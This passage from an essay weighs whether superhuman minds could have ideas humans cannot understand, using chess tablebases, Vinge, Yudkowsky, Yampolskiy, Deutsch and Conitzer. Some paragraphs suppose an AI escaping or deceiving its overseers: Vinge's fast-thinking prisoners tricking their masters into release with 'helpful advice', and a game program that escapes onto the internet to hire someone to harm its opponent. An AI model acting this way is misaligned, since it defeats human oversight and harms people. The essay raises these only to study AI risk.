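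Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, believes there is nothing in these wins to understand. He was replying online to David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, who had suggested that people can mostly make sense of superhuman chess because it is still chess. Gwern argued that any human understanding of a fifty-move win played from a table is largely illusory. In his view, the best moves are brute facts that depend on the whole tree of possible games, with no small, self-contained idea behind them, such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once). He thinks even an arbitrarily intelligent mind could probably not understand them, just as it could find no reason why the billionth digit of π is what it is. He also compares them to the digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen computer program will eventually stop.

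The comparison with omega is too strong. No program much shorter than a long run of omega's digits can produce them, so those digits are patternless in a strict sense. A short program can produce the digits of π, and one can also produce a tablebase, because the rules of chess and the backwards procedure fit on a few pages. A 549-move win may still lack an explanation inside Michie's window, meaning one that is both short and quick to use. Gwern could be right that none exists, but nobody has proved it, and people's failure to find one so far is weak evidence. The same doubt applies to some very long computer proofs in mathematics.

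There may be no good reason why a position takes exactly 31 moves to win, or why one queen move wins a single move faster than another. Even so, a player could understand a slower way to win, because winning requires only a method that keeps making progress. Browne's method took 19 more moves than necessary and still won. Under the fifty-move rule, however, a slower win may come too late.

If Gwern is right, these wins are no evidence that a superhuman mind would have thoughts beyond ours, because such a mind wouldn't understand the wins either. Its only advantage over humans in following the proof would be a better memory and more time, and the shared-knowledge view allows for that gap in capacity.

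Manheim answered that tablebases demonstrate the power of exhaustive search rather than intelligence. In his view, computers play endings so well because they memorize or look further ahead, not because they have better judgment. He thinks this matters in areas such as the design of viruses or tiny machines, where the possibilities far outnumber those in a chess ending and grow so fast that even a very capable AI could not search through them all. A superhuman mind will not get very far in those areas if success depends on this kind of search, but it may be able to do things that humans cannot understand if success depends on powerful intuitions.

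This is a fair objection to using tablebases as a model of superhuman thought, since looking up a move is hardly thinking. But a superhuman mind could also run searches, and the results would affect people whether or not the searches counted as intelligence. Later in the exchange, Manheim himself used chess endings as a model of superhuman thought. When someone suggested that people could probably understand a superhuman machine's inventions if it taught them, he replied that a cure or a space probe might look more like a random set of actions than like something an engineer had designed.

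The same person suggested a third possibility, that there is an elegant way to look at these endings which nobody has written down yet. Today's machines may know too little about human minds to write a good textbook. If so, the problem is at least partly a lack of knowledge, which teachers have already overcome for some of the simpler endings. John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, used Thompson's tables to write *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, which explains queen against rook in terms a strong player can learn.

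The same may not be possible for a win of 549 moves. Its textbook would need landmarks, positions that a player could recognize and aim for, close enough together for a human to calculate the moves between them. If people learned the landmarks and then beat the tablebase from positions they had never seen, Gwern would be wrong about that ending, though their failure would not prove him right. Researchers have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, but they could look for those concepts in its neural network, whereas a tablebase has only its entries.

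## Why a smarter mind is hard to predict, from the 1980s

Anyone with a printed tablebase could look up every move a perfect opponent would make, but no such table exists for most of what minds do. The American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had this problem when he tried to write about a character more intelligent than himself.

### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962 as a high-school senior, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). Its hero is a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. Olson writes in *Singularity*, a survey of Vinge's fiction, that a computer has raised the chimp to human intelligence and that all he really wants is to read.

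Vinge never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. He did try a similar story, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge described this in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), in a passage quoted at the start of *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and artificial intelligence. He concluded that all writers have this problem when they imagine minds greater than ours, because they can no longer extrapolate from what they know.

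Campbell's "can't" is too strong for some kinds of superior mind. An author can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second, and can look up anything the character is supposed to know. This lets the author portray a character who is quick or well informed, but not one who has ideas the author would never have, even with unlimited time. In an interview with Strange Horizons, Vinge described ways he avoided the problem in his novels, such as having a huge disaster send civilization back to a lower level of technology, or dividing the galaxy into zones that limit how far progress can go.

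The idea became famous through *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper Vinge gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded", and wrote that science fiction authors already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

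Vinge argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error in the real world. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" would be a mind like ours that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that ten years for the prisoners would be about five minutes for the masters. He thought the prisoners would, within a few years of their own time, come up with some "helpful advice" that tricked the masters into releasing them. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better mind as well as a faster one. Vinge asked whether a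 dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

The weakly superhuman mind would only create a capacity gap. It would think the kind of thoughts humans have, but it would get through about 2,700 years of them in a day, so nobody could read the full record. The dog's limit seems to be cognitive closure, since more time doesn't help it. But the dog example does not show that a strongly superhuman mind would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Vinge admitted it is hard to say what such a mind would be like. His most specific suggestions were that it could communicate far faster than speech, and that parts of it could separate, copy themselves and merge. Being such a mind would be very strange, but its reasoning might still be easy to follow. If two mathematicians merged their memories, other mathematicians could presumably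 still read their proofs.

### Deriving Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns the writer's problem into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Suppose an average club player could predict Deep Blue's move in any position. She could then play those moves against Kasparov herself, and she would be at least as strong as Deep Blue. Since she is much weaker, she cannot predict all its moves.

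The argument leaves open that she could predict most of Deep Blue's moves. She might be right 95 percent of the time and still be a much weaker player, because a single bad move can lose a game of chess. If her errors were independent, she would get through a 40-move game without one only 13 percent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). When Deep Blue has only one legal move, or must recapture a queen, she can predict its move as well as anyone.

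Vinge's principle applies only in domains too complicated for the weaker player to play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, people who know the basic strategy never lose, so no machine can play better than they do. They may still be unable to predict whether a perfect program will start in the center or in a corner, but only because both moves are equally good.

The prediction must also come from the player's own thinking. A reader of Arbital's article objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so find its next move. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, and someone who spent a minute on each would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work. A tablebase makes prediction easy, but the person using it only looks up the move. Vinge's principle describes a capacity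 gap, since the limit depends on how much a player can work out in the time available.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof needs the same qualification about tools. Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict specific actions, and he allows that they can do better than chance. He also distinguishes unpredictability from being impossible to explain or understand.

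Being unable to predict a move is different from being unable to understand it. A chess player who would never have found a queen sacrifice may understand it after seeing the checkmate it leads to. Similarly, Go experts did not expect AlphaGo's move 37 in 2016, but that does not show that they could not learn why it was good.

### Surer of the result, less sure of the move

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, an onlooker may become less able to predict its next move and more confident about how the game will end.

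This is possible because the two predictions rely on different evidence. To predict the next move, the onlooker must judge the position as well as the program does. To predict the result, she only needs to know the program's goal and how much stronger it is than its opponent, which their Elo ratings show. Many sequences of moves lead to a win, so she doesn't need to know which one the program will choose.

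Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an onlooker writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The onlooker therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

She should also draw different conclusions from their surprising moves. Suppose she gives a 50 percent chance to a sensible rook move and 1 percent to a move that seems to throw away the queen. If RandomBlue plays the queen move, it has picked that move by chance, and she expects it to lose sooner than she had thought. If Deep Blue plays the queen move, it must have rated that move above every other. It has probably found an advantage that she missed, so she should rate its chances of winning even higher.

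Someone with unlimited time to calculate would not have this problem, because she could work out which moves were best and would not need to spread her probabilities over bad ones. Everyone else's probabilities leave out the important fact that Deep Blue chooses moves because they are good.

Surprising moves are good evidence of intelligence only when they keep leading to success. A grandmaster may fail to predict a beginner's blunder, and the moves of RandomBlue, which plays at random, are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's.

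Confidence about the outcome also depends on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers gave it one, but people might have to infer an unfamiliar mind's goal from what it has already achieved. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. Engineers who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently and conclude that the machine's designer was intelligent.

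Even a correct prediction of the outcome may not be very reassuring. In chess, how the winner wins hardly matters to anyone else, but Yampolskiy points out that there are endless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most are unsafe or have bad side effects. If people ask a superhuman mind to end a disease, they can be confident that it will succeed and still know little about what else it will do on the way.

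### The eleventh century and the air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher known for his warnings about AI, proposed a broader term in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our own minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board. But he knows that it won't knock the board over, so its behavior in the wider world is easy for him to contain in this sense.

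An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us. Yudkowsky describes a program that is less competent than people overall but searches possibilities that people find hard to think about. A domain may also be less simple than it looks. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program can only draw against a person who knows the strategy, unless it finds a way to turn its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet, and pays a bystander to punch the person.

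The richness of the domain matters most. A domain is rich, roughly, if more thinking keeps producing better solutions. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives two examples that are not rich. One is a game like noughts and crosses, which a person can explore completely. The other is a problem with one excellent solution and no clues for finding it, on which even a very capable agent might do no better than a human. Human psychology, by contrast, seems to be rich, with many ways to influence people that nobody has thought of yet.

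Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it knows facts that we don't and can use them to make plans that we would not recognize in advance as successful. He gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They would understand a plan to bring cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But they would not recognize a sketch of a modern air conditioner as a good solution unless someone ran the machine or explained how it worked.

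A teacher could change that, perhaps in a few days. The teacher might begin with wet skin, which feels cold as it dries because water takes up heat when it evaporates. The next example might be a hand pump, which gets warm because squeezing a gas heats it. An air conditioner uses both facts. It lets a liquid evaporate indoors and take up heat from the room. Then it squeezes the vapor until the vapor is hotter than the air outside, so that it gives off heat there and turns back into liquid. When the pressure drops, the liquid gets cold and can take up heat from the room again.

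The eleventh-century householder in this example had the same kind of brain as a modern engineer and lacked only some facts. The shared-knowledge view allows for this kind of knowledge gap. Yudkowsky's description makes the gap clear, because he rules out both a demonstration and an explanation. That makes sense, since his subject is whether people could recognize a good plan in advance. But the example is no evidence that a plan could remain incomprehensible after a good explanation.

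Yampolskiy quotes a related argument, that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were biologically human. If a thousand years of discoveries can make so much difference between equally capable minds, a better mind with new discoveries would presumably be even harder to predict. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that humans couldn't be taught those discoveries.

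The householder's ignorance is still a serious problem if he has to approve the plan before anyone builds the machine. He could test an air conditioner by building one and seeing whether the room gets colder. Nobody can safely do this with a plan that can't be undone, such as releasing a new organism into the wild. The householder could ask for lessons instead, but they take time, and the only available teacher may be the one who wants the plan approved. If the lessons rely on facts that no human has discovered, he will also need experiments to check those facts.

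A person can also know why a plan works without knowing everything it will do. Engineers understood how refrigerators and air conditioners cooled a room, and for about forty years they filled many of them with chlorofluorocarbons. In 1974, chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A superhuman mind might foresee a side effect like this, but a person who had followed only its explanation of how the cooling worked would not.

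People sometimes know enough to tell that a plan won't work, however clever its author is. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, where the rules are so well established that people can be confident no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. A judge could reject a plan that relied on doing so, even if the judge were far less intelligent than the plan's author. Plans are harder to judge in domains where people don't know the rules well enough to rule things out.

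### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

The air conditioner example leaves open whether people would be unable to understand some plans however much they were taught. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that they would. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, nobody can provide an explanation that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. Much of his case depends on the very high standard these definitions set.

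Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide whether to give them a mortgage. A complete explanation of a refusal would list all hundred facts and all the network's weights, which would be useless to the applicant. The system could instead give just the two most important facts, but Yampolskiy objects that this would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and a decision based on the top two alone might have been different.

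The short explanation can leave out facts and still be accurate if those facts could not have changed the decision. Suppose a simpler system adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. An applicant loses 60 points for unpaid debts and 30 for having no income, and the other 98 facts can add at most 50. Her total cannot be higher than −40, so her debts and lack of income were enough for a refusal. If another applicant loses only 20 points on debts and income, the other facts could bring his total up to 30, and an explanation that mentions only debts and income might well mislead him. In a neural network, the contributions don't simply add up, so it may be much harder to show that the omitted facts could not have mattered.

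Yampolskiy also tries to prove the point mathematically, using the fact that no method can compress every possible message without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only six shorter strings, four with two digits and two with one, so no code can give each of the eight its own shorter string. He treats each decision, together with the data and the model behind it, as a long string. Some of these strings must be incompressible, so he infers that for some decisions, any explanation must either be at least as complex as the complete model or leave out relevant information.

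The weak point is the word "relevant". Lossless compression keeps all the information needed to rebuild the original exactly, but an explanation only has to keep what matters to the question. A description of every molecule in a container of gas would be extremely long, and perhaps no shorter version could preserve it all, but people can still explain in a sentence or two why heating the container raises the pressure. In his paper on unpredictability, Yampolskiy himself notes that people can usually predict ordinary physical processes without knowing what particular atoms do.

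He also uses two different ideas of explanation. When he discusses the mortgage, he wants an account of everything that went into the decision. Later he says that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct, and imagines a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. That proof need not describe what happened inside the program. Similarly, the difference of squares explains why 8,051 is 83 × 97, even if the friend who announced the answer found it by trying one prime after another. This short explanation is enough to check the answer, but someone deciding whether to trust the friend's method on other numbers also needs to know what the method was.

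So an adequate explanation may exist even when every complete one is too long to understand. Some decisions might still have no adequate short explanation, as Gwern Branwen believes about the longest wins in chess endings. The compression argument can't establish this, because it shows only that some strings among all possible ones are incompressible. Those strings may not include any real decision, and even if they do, a person might not need the incompressible part.

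Yampolskiy objects that a machine limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to reject the best one, and that doing so might itself be dangerous. The loss can be large or small. Walter Browne's slow method was good enough to win with queen against rook, but the second-best treatment might not be good enough in a medical emergency.

Yampolskiy's other arguments are about the limits of human minds. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above about 250 would be beyond everyone, since no one has ever scored so high. But an IQ score only compares a person with other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, so we would not expect to find one such person among eight billion. Nobody has shown that any particular concept requires that score. Yampolskiy accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, as we would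 expect on the shared-knowledge view. He adds that both could be beyond the smartest human, but he gives no example.

He also argues that no human could fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of states and those minds have many more. This would follow if understanding something required a separate mental state for each state that thing can be in. But a child who has learned to add understands infinitely many possible sums, although she will only ever think about a few.

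Another comparison comes from the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because it eventually runs out of memory to count them, while a machine with expandable memory can. Yampolskiy says that humans would be similarly limited compared with a superintelligence, which might hold a trillion items in mind where people hold about seven. He concedes that in theory, "given infinite time", humans and a superintelligence are in the same class. People already get past seven items by writing things down, but the remaining gap in capacity could be enormous.

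Yampolskiy's last mathematical argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He proposes to match decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, so that some decisions would have no explanation. He admits that the matching may not preserve meaning. If it doesn't, we can't learn anything about why a bank refused a loan from the fact that a statement has no proof. Also, a superhuman mind can't prove a statement in a system where it is unprovable, so there is no proof in that system for humans to fail to understand.

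### What insects can predict about people

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claims, hoping to have them examined more carefully. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that 13 did. Several of them thought "unknowable" was an exaggeration. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that economists could predict some of the behavior of competing superintelligences, and that people could learn a lot about the future by asking what values the machines' creators would have. The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and replied that the laws of physics would still rule out many possibilities.

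In an open debate on a mailing list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) later discussed the popular comparison between humans and insects. Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict people quite well at the level that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which do try to catch them, and lice, ants and cockroaches have long lived successfully alongside humans. An insect that avoids a hand doesn't know why the hand is there. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about a far superior mind without coming close to understanding its thoughts.

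His example shows that it is possible to predict behavior without understanding it, whereas a chess player can often understand a move that she failed to predict. It also shows that prediction may offer little comfort, since cockroaches survive among people but cannot foresee an exterminator.

In the same debate, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that technology would probably produce superhuman intelligence and that this would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He expected the change to be about as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish. This is more modest than claiming an opaque wall, but it is still a claim about understanding, which Vinge's principle does not support. The principle does imply that people who build a mind smarter than themselves must approve its design without knowing exactly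 what it will do. They would have to rely on what they know about its goals and methods, or examine its plans one at a time. Whether they could understand a plan once it was explained depends on whether the comparison with chimpanzees is right.

*Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) quotes an argument by Damien Sullivan. He said that people who expect AI to become superintelligent usually assume the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple kind of general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Sullivan found it incoherent to assume this and then expect the resulting machine to do something no such computer could. A person with enough paper and time can imitate a general-purpose computer, so a person could also carry out any procedure the machine used. As far as anyone knows, a chimpanzee can't do this even with unlimited paper.

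This argument suggests that humans are more like Vinge's slow-thinking masters than his dog, but it only addresses whether they can carry out the steps. Someone could work through a superhuman program by hand for centuries, get every line right, and still have no idea what the program was thinking about. An optimist needs a further argument about explanation to show that people could also understand its ideas, and David Deutsch later tried to supply one.

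## The reply that shared rules and knowledge are enough, from 2011

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, published his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He claims that all progress comes from one human activity, the search for good explanations. He calls an explanation good if people cannot easily change it without ruining it. The ancient Greeks' explanation of winter, that the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld, is bad because a different goddess with a different reason would account for winter just as well. The tilt of the earth's axis is a much better explanation. It implies that Australia has its winter in July, and nobody could drop that implication and keep the rest.

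Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch asks what capacity our brains are supposed to lack. If it is speed or memory, computers can supply more, as pencil and paper did for centuries. If it is something that no automation could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers an appeal to the supernatural. He sees believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain as no improvement on believing in myths like that of Persephone.

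Deutsch concludes that humans are universal explainers, beings able to understand anything that can be explained. An alien or a machine might think faster or remember more, but it could never have an explanation that humans were unable to understand. This contradicts McGinn's claim about consciousness and goes well beyond Davidson, who argued only against the possibility of languages that humans could not interpret at all. It also affects Deutsch's belief that machines with general intelligence would pose no greater risk than humans do, which is the subject of the podcast episode *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*.

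The charge of supernaturalism is unfair to Rees. He said only that some explanations may be beyond human understanding, not that some things have no explanation. If a superhuman mind had a precise theory that passed every test, that theory would be a good explanation by Deutsch's own standard, even if no human could understand it.

Deutsch's better objection is that the supposed limit is arbitrary. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch* (2022), Dwarkesh Patel asked him what could show that he was wrong. Deutsch replied that no experiment could, because his theory is philosophical, but that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable statements by proving that no general procedure can settle them. Saying "It would be arrogant to think we can understand everything" doesn't explain why we can't. Without an explanation, Deutsch said,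 a person could equally well claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute ago.

The demand is reasonable, but Chomsky and Fodor had already tried to meet it by arguing that the same structure that lets a mind form some concepts keeps it from forming others. Their explanation may be wrong, but it isn't arbitrary. Even if nobody could explain why human understanding should have a limit, Deutsch would still need to explain why it should have none, and for that he relies on the idea of universality.

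### Running a program and grasping an explanation

A system is computationally universal if it can carry out any program, given enough time and memory. Laptops have this property, and so does a person with a pencil and plenty of paper. Explanatory universality is the ability to grasp any explanation. Deep Dish's *Book Review*, an enthusiastic but critical essay on Deutsch's book, describes computational universality as necessary but not sufficient for what makes humans special. A hacker can make a Game Boy run any conceivable program, but the Game Boy does not write poetry or explore the cosmos.

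Deutsch also distinguishes the two. In the book, he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He thinks there could be intermediate levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes there are none.

When Deutsch spoke to Patel, he divided his case into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that a brain can run any program, so its only limits are speed and memory. Even if aliens had a special part of the brain for concepts that humans lack, he said, that part would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send could do the same job. By the same reasoning, if a person were born without the part of the brain needed for love, surgeons could in principle fit an artificial one, and the person would then be able to love.

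This shows only that a brain could gain an ability it lacks. Deutsch thinks that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect, but he does not conclude that apes can understand quantum theory as they are. His case therefore depends on his claim about software, that humans already have a program for creating explanations and that this program has no upper limit. The theory of computation can't establish this claim, since it applies to the ape's brain too.

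The philosopher John Searle described a case that illustrates the gap between the two kinds of universality. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are excellent, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man still doesn't understand it. A person who carried out a superhuman program by hand would likewise produce its answers without understanding them.

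Deutsch also discusses universality in number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, while ten digits and the rule of place value are enough for every whole number. But that system is universal only for whole numbers, and it needs new notation to express one third or the square root of two exactly. Perhaps humans are likewise universal only for the kinds of explanation they have met so far, and would have no way of noticing the others. Deutsch could correctly reply that humans invented fractions and roots when they needed them, but the only extensions we know of are the ones humans managed to make.

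One of his examples separates understanding from prediction. Suppose the laws of physics contained a function that no procedure could calculate. Physicists would write it as *f*(*x*) and be unable to make some predictions. According to Deutsch, they could still understand the function's properties, and through them the physical world.

### A billion steps by hand

A person doing one operation a second, without breaks, would take about 32 years to do a billion. A modern chess program needs more than a billion operations to evaluate one position. In DeepMind's published design for AlphaZero, the main part of the network is a stack of 19 blocks with two layers each. Each layer has 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. To calculate one of them, the network takes the previous layer's 256 numbers for that square and for each of the eight squares around it, multiplies each number by a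 fixed weight, and adds the results. This takes 256 × 9 = 2,304 multiplications. A layer has 256 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so it needs about 38 million multiplications, and all 38 layers need about 1.4 billion.

A person doing one multiplication a second would take 45 years to finish one evaluation, not counting the additions, and would end up with a single number and no explanation of it. If choosing a move took 10,000 evaluations, it would take 450,000 years.

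Deutsch admits that such limits exist. He told Patel that nobody could solve some versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. But he argues that people can share in any improvement, because if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think equally fast.

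A person with a computer can get AlphaZero's evaluation almost immediately without following the calculation. Deutsch's book quotes Einstein as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. Einstein's notes helped because he could read them, pick out what mattered, and go on thinking about it, but nobody could do that with a calculation of 1.4 billion multiplications.

The other possibility is to put the technology inside people's heads. Patel doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains easily or without limit. Even if they could, the enlarged mind would be the one that understood the machine, and it might be no better at explaining the idea to an ordinary person than a physicist is at explaining quantum theory to a five-year-old.

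Deutsch distinguishes what a system lacks the resources to do from what it could not do with any amount of resources. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, he used a stricter standard and reserved the word "universality" for machines that don't need impractical amounts of time or memory. A person with a pencil does not meet that standard, because describing the state of 300 quantum bits might require them to write down 2³⁰⁰ ordinary numbers. This is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

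Yet people do understand what quantum computers do, and Deutsch helped create one of the clearest examples. Suppose a function gives 0 or 1 for every string of 300 binary digits, and we know that it either always gives the same answer or gives each answer for exactly half of the strings. An ordinary computer might have to try 2²⁹⁹ + 1 strings to be certain which. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm evaluates the function only once, and students learn why that is enough from about a page of algebra. They understand a process that no human could carry out by hand. This supports Deutsch's optimism better than computational universality does, although it is only one case, and humans designed the algorithm.

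### Are all humans universal explainers?

If human understanding has no upper limit, why do people differ so much in what they understand? Patel said that 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, and that those who score there cannot find the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether people at this level could explain quantum computing.

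Deutsch said they could, if they learned enough. He accepts that some people have brain damage that prevents it, but he thinks a problem that affects a quarter of the population must be one of software, roughly the ideas and habits a mind runs on. His example was Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but he will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much more than a language, but Deutsch sees no barrier in principle.

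Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that the differences between people are largely inborn. Deutsch suggested that an unknown factor might be responsible, such as how well parents treat a child between three and a half and four and a half. Twins might share a trait, he said, that leads different parents to treat them alike. Patel pointed out that all these parents would have to be responding to a trait that no researcher had identified. Deutsch answered that parents take in a great deal about their children without being aware of it.

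By Deutsch's own standard this is a bad explanation, because he could adjust the unknown trait and the unknown treatment to fit almost any result. But the twin studies are weaker evidence against universality than Patel implied. If people inherit differences in speed and memory, everyone might still be a universal explainer, with some people much slower than others. The studies are harder to reconcile with what Deutsch told KERA (2011), a Texas radio station, when he called intelligence a misleading term and denied that intellectual success comes from any innate ability. Deep Dish calls the research on intelligence the biggest challenge to the theory.

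A harder question for Deutsch is where universality begins. He treats it as something a mind either has or lacks, so there should be a line somewhere between people with severe brain damage and ordinary adults. If the ability to create explanations instead comes in degrees, a superhuman mind might have more of it than any human.

Patel raised the possibility that creativity comes in degrees, using the example of a cat that wants to open a door. The cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. It seems to have formed a theory about the handle and tested it. If cats have a limited kind of creativity, human creativity might be limited too.

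Deutsch doesn't think the cat is creative. Its genes contain sophisticated programs for dealing with branches and undergrowth, and these also work on a door. A wolf runs through a pattern of trees that no wolf has ever seen, but another wolf in the same situation would do the same thing. When a dog gets stuck in a bush, it can only shake itself, because it has no idea of making things temporarily worse to get out. Humans can tell stories around a campfire. This takes less complicated programming than hunting, but Deutsch considers it the same kind of activity as explaining.

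He may be right about cats, but he has no independent account of creativity with which to decide such cases. Deep Dish objects that "creativity" is a black box that can explain away anything inconvenient, including each new achievement of AI, and notes that Deutsch admits nobody knows what it is. If nobody knows how the program works, it is hard to be confident that it has no upper limit.

### Chimpanzees, ants and the threshold of language

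Comparisons with animals are probably the most popular argument for the incomprehensibility view. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, but no chimpanzee understands trigonometry. If a fairly small difference keeps chimpanzees from understanding so much, an intelligence above ours by a similar margin might understand just as much that we can't.

The usual reply is that humans crossed a threshold when they acquired language, rather than just moving further along a scale. Language allows people to build an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary, ask for explanations, and correct each other's mistakes. Writing then removed the limit on how much they could keep track of. On this view, the step from chimpanzee to human could happen only once. A later improvement would be like a more convenient way to write numbers, which might save time but could not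 express any whole number that the old notation couldn't.

A chimpanzee looking at an ant could not have claimed the same for itself, because it cannot make claims at all, and that is some evidence for the threshold. But being able to discuss the limits of understanding does not show that one has no such limits. Nagel's nine-year-olds have a language too, and they could give this whole argument while still being unable to understand relativity.

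Evolution also makes it hard to believe that humans are near the top of the scale of intelligence. Human brains have probably changed little in the past 20,000 years, and civilization appeared only late in that period. If our ancestors built civilizations almost as soon as they were able to, we are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to do so. This doesn't refute Deutsch, because humans could be universal explainers even if they were the slowest possible ones.

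Conitzer, a computer scientist, extends the comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He asks whether people could give sensible instructions to a machine as far above them as they are above ants. He expects such a machine to have options that no human could have thought of. He can't give an example because he is human himself, so he writes short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants.

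In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many ants. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants can recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Other humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and even afterwards they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

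As Conitzer says, the memoirs describe what such a gap would be like but are not evidence that one will exist. Conitzer also considers why the gap might be smaller. Perhaps a superhuman machine would understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations could by working together. People could then still contribute usefully to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help.

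He finds it implausible that humans are already near the top, given how recently they appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let human understanding keep growing. But that would be enough only if nothing significant were permanently beyond us, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He assumes that brains stay roughly as they are, which rules out Deutsch's suggestion of adding hardware to them.

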